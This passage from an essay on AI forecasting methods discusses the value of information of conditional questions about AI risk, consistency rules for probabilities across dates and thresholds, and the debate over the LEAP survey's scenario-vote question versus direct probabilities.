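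McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much the answer is expected to change someone's belief. They report it as a percentage of the maximum, which is roughly the share of the uncertainty about the ultimate question that the answer would remove. Suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance, and a warning sign with a 20% chance of appearing would raise that to 30%. If the sign doesn't appear, the estimate has to fall to 5% for the average to stay at 10%. Measured in bits, uncertainty would fall by about 14% on average once the person learned whether the sign had appeared. It would fall by only about 0.5% for a sign that would raise the estimate to 90% but had a 0.1% chance of appearing. A good question therefore needs an event that would change the estimate substantially and is reasonably likely to happen.

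The table shows four of the questions and the average share of uncertainty each would remove.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers spend over $5 million trying to stop an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, there is still no AGI that passes several tests of whether it is safely aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
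| By 2050, machines match human intelligence (from Metaculus) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The two groups disagreed about the risk and about which evidence would be most informative. The superforecasters would learn most from concrete harm, while the experts would also learn a lot from advances in capability or failures of alignment. A question can therefore be informative to one group and nearly useless to the other.

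The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions they rated scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. Popular questions about AI films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00%.

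This result is promising, but the sample was very small. One superforecaster with a strong opinion heavily influenced the average for the question about people losing access to money and elections. The comparison also somewhat favoured the interview questions, because most of them had been filtered for informativeness, while the platform questions were chosen for popularity. The ratings are also people's predictions of how they will change their minds, which can't be checked until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

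Many of the forecasters also found conditional probabilities hard. Their first answers often broke the rule that

P(extinction) ≥ P(sign) × P(extinction | sign).

The right-hand side is the chance that both happen, which can't be greater than the chance of extinction alone. The survey software flagged answers that broke this rule and asked for new ones. The rule also limits how much a likely event can raise the estimated risk. The superforecasters said on average that the loss of access to money and elections would multiply their estimate of the risk by 13.4. A forecaster who gives that answer can give the event a chance of at most 1/13.4, or about 7.5%.

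A coherent answer can still depend heavily on the format. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post, describes an earlier survey by the institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. If the format changes the starting probability that much, it probably changes the conditional probabilities too.

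In August 2024, ten questions from the project opened to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that runs until 2100.

### Several dates and several thresholds

Linked questions don't have to be conditional. The simplest kind of set asks about one event at several dates. Metaculus (2023) did this with the question of when AI will resolve the site's own yes-or-no questions. The answer for 2025 was No. The 60 forecasters gave 70% for 2030 and 85% for 2035. Together, these imply that if it hasn't happened by 2030, the chance of it happening in the next five years is

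(0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 50%.

The probability that an event happens by a given date can't fall as the date moves later. On a market, traders can profit when prices break this rule. Suppose Yes costs 40 cents for the end of 2027 but only 35 cents for the end of 2028. A trader can buy No on the earlier question for 60 cents and Yes on the later one for 35. At least one of the two contracts must pay a dollar, so the trader makes at least 5 cents. Surveys have no traders, so the organisers have to check the answers for consistency themselves.

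The rule doesn't apply to questions about what will be true *on* a given date. For example, a Chinese model could easily be more likely to lead a ranking at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2028.

This check is also easy to pass. The ordinary forecasters who gave Assad's government a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six passed it, but their answers imply that if the government survived the first three months, it had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. Converting cumulative probabilities into the risk for each period makes such problems much easier to see.

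The panel's forecasts about government restrictions look better by this test. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. If no restriction has happened yet, these forecasts imply a chance of about 18% a year between 2028 and 2030, and about 16% a year between 2030 and 2034.

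That question also shows why it can help to ask about neighbouring events. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the order didn't count because the models were already public. A second question about restrictions *after* release would have covered it.

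A set of thresholds at one date works the same way, except that the probability can't rise as the threshold gets higher. With enough thresholds, the set becomes a numerical forecast.

### Rewriting a deadline question

The question about the Erdős problems can be rewritten as a set of questions with three thresholds, three dates and two budgets. The table gives the first forecaster's made-up answers for the $300 budget.

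| Share of problems solved | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% (7 problems) | 45% | 62% | 80% |
| At least 25% (17 problems) | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| At least 50% (34 problems) | 6% | 16% | 38% |

The original deadline question, with the budget fixed, gives only the 20% in the middle row. The full set also gives a 25% chance of ending 2027 between the first two thresholds and a 16% chance of crossing the middle threshold during 2028. It also shows that the forecaster expects steady progress, which the 20% alone does not. The $3,000 version has its own table, with 46% in place of the 20%. Its probabilities should never be lower than those for $300, because an AI with the larger budget doesn't have to spend all of it.

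The rules could read as follows:

- **What counts.** All publicly available AIs count together. A problem counts once an AI has solved it in an official test, and it stays counted. Solutions that companies announce from their own attempts don't count.
- **Test conditions.** The testers run every model at both budgets, allow one final answer per problem, and publish the software and the total cost. Results count if they appear within three months of the date.
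- **Problems solved elsewhere.** If anyone publishes a solution before an AI finds one in an official test, the problem leaves the set, since later models could look it up. The percentages then apply to the problems that remain.
- **Retirement.** If the testers stop, or other people's solutions reduce the set to fewer than 34 problems, a named successor with unsolved problems and the same budgets takes over for the remaining dates. If there is no successor, those dates are void. Dates that have already passed keep their results.

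The third rule is imperfect because people will probably solve the easier problems first, and a percentage doesn't correct for the remaining ones being harder. But forecasters at least know the rule in advance, unlike the Manifold traders who had to guess whether a corrected FrontierMath would count.

### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

Another way to link forecasts is to describe a few whole futures, or scenarios, instead of setting a separate condition for each benchmark. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first full report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, used three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all software jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses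 people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

In the survey, panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching" the general level of progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute first reported these figures as the chances of the two scenarios, although the panellists hadn't given a probability for either.

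In the November 2025 forum post, a critic objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress, and there was no option for less. The critic thought this could anchor the answers, so that people who expected AI to stagnate would treat substantial progress as the minimum. In a later comment, the critic noted that the Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, although the slow scenario has robots doing some chores by 2030.

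One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse. Some panellists had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The reply answers the worry about missing options but doesn't address anchoring. The institute could test for anchoring by showing some people a slower set of scenarios.

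Each scenario also combines software, research, writing and robots, which may progress at very different speeds, and adding more scenarios wouldn't solve this problem. By 2030, AI might match the rapid scenario in software but fall short of the slow one in housework. Panellists in the survey had to choose the best match overall, so their votes will depend partly on how much weight each of them gives to housework.

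The other objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. A poll analyst who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win. The forecaster titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, who credits Yarrow Bouchard with first noticing the mistake, worked out how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if that happens, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

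0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%.

The survey's actual question, about the percentage of panellists, is different again. If 90% and 20% are the shares of the panel that would vote for "rapid" in each case, the best single answer is the average, 36%, under squared-error scoring and the median, 20%, under absolute-error scoring. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted to answering a different question from the one asked.

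The institute defended asking about votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward good ones. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, added that someone with fixed opinions can still give a useful forecast of what other experts will say. These are good reasons to ask the question, but the answers still aren't probabilities of the scenarios, and the institute changed its wording. By 2 December 2025 the report said that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that this was a fair point.

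As a replacement, titotal suggested asking for the probability of each scenario directly and adding questions about the panel's votes that the institute could score. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did the first part in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They used similar scenarios but asked people for their own probability of each, and for economic forecasts if it happened. The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

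The conditional forecasts separated two sources of disagreement. An economist who expects little growth may doubt that AI will improve much, or may expect powerful AI but doubt that it will change the economy quickly. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mainly from the second source. Economists forecast annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly, and they were much less certain of that figure than of their overall forecast. A deadline question such as "Will growth exceed 5% by 2050?" would have mixed the two sources.

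### Where plain deadline questions are better

Deadline questions are easy to write, quick to answer, and easy to trade on a market such as Manifold, so more people may take part. Metaculus's yes-or-no question about FrontierMath in 2025 attracted 293 forecasters, while the version that asked for the score had fifteen early in the year. The difference is large, though the format may not be the only reason for it.

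Some decisions are also yes or no. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model above a certain level of hacking ability without stronger security. The security takes a year to build and costs $10 million. If the model reaches the level before the security is ready, delaying the release will cost $60 million. The company should start building now if the chance of reaching the level within a year is more than 10/60, or about 17%. It needs the probability for that threshold and date, and how far the model exceeds the level matters very little. Forecasts for more dates would help only if the company could start later, and forecasts for more thresholds would help only if it might change its promise.

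Sets and conditional forecasts take much more work than single questions. The Erdős set requires 18 probabilities instead of one. At 20 minutes a question, the main survey for the conditional trees took each superforecaster more than four hours. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to rate the questions afterwards, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that such complicated questions are also less fun for the public. Forecasting combinations of events takes even more work. The team asked the superforecasters about every combination of four events, which required 16 forecasts, and ten events would have required 1,024.

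Forecasters then learn less when a condition fails, because the forecasts that depend on it are void and get no score. If a forecast depends on three independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, only one such forecast in eight will be scored on average. When the condition is a scenario such as "rapid" progress, someone also has to decide whether progress was rapid before anyone knows which forecasts are void. Question writers can limit both problems by using a single condition that is likely and easy to check, such as the release of a particular model.
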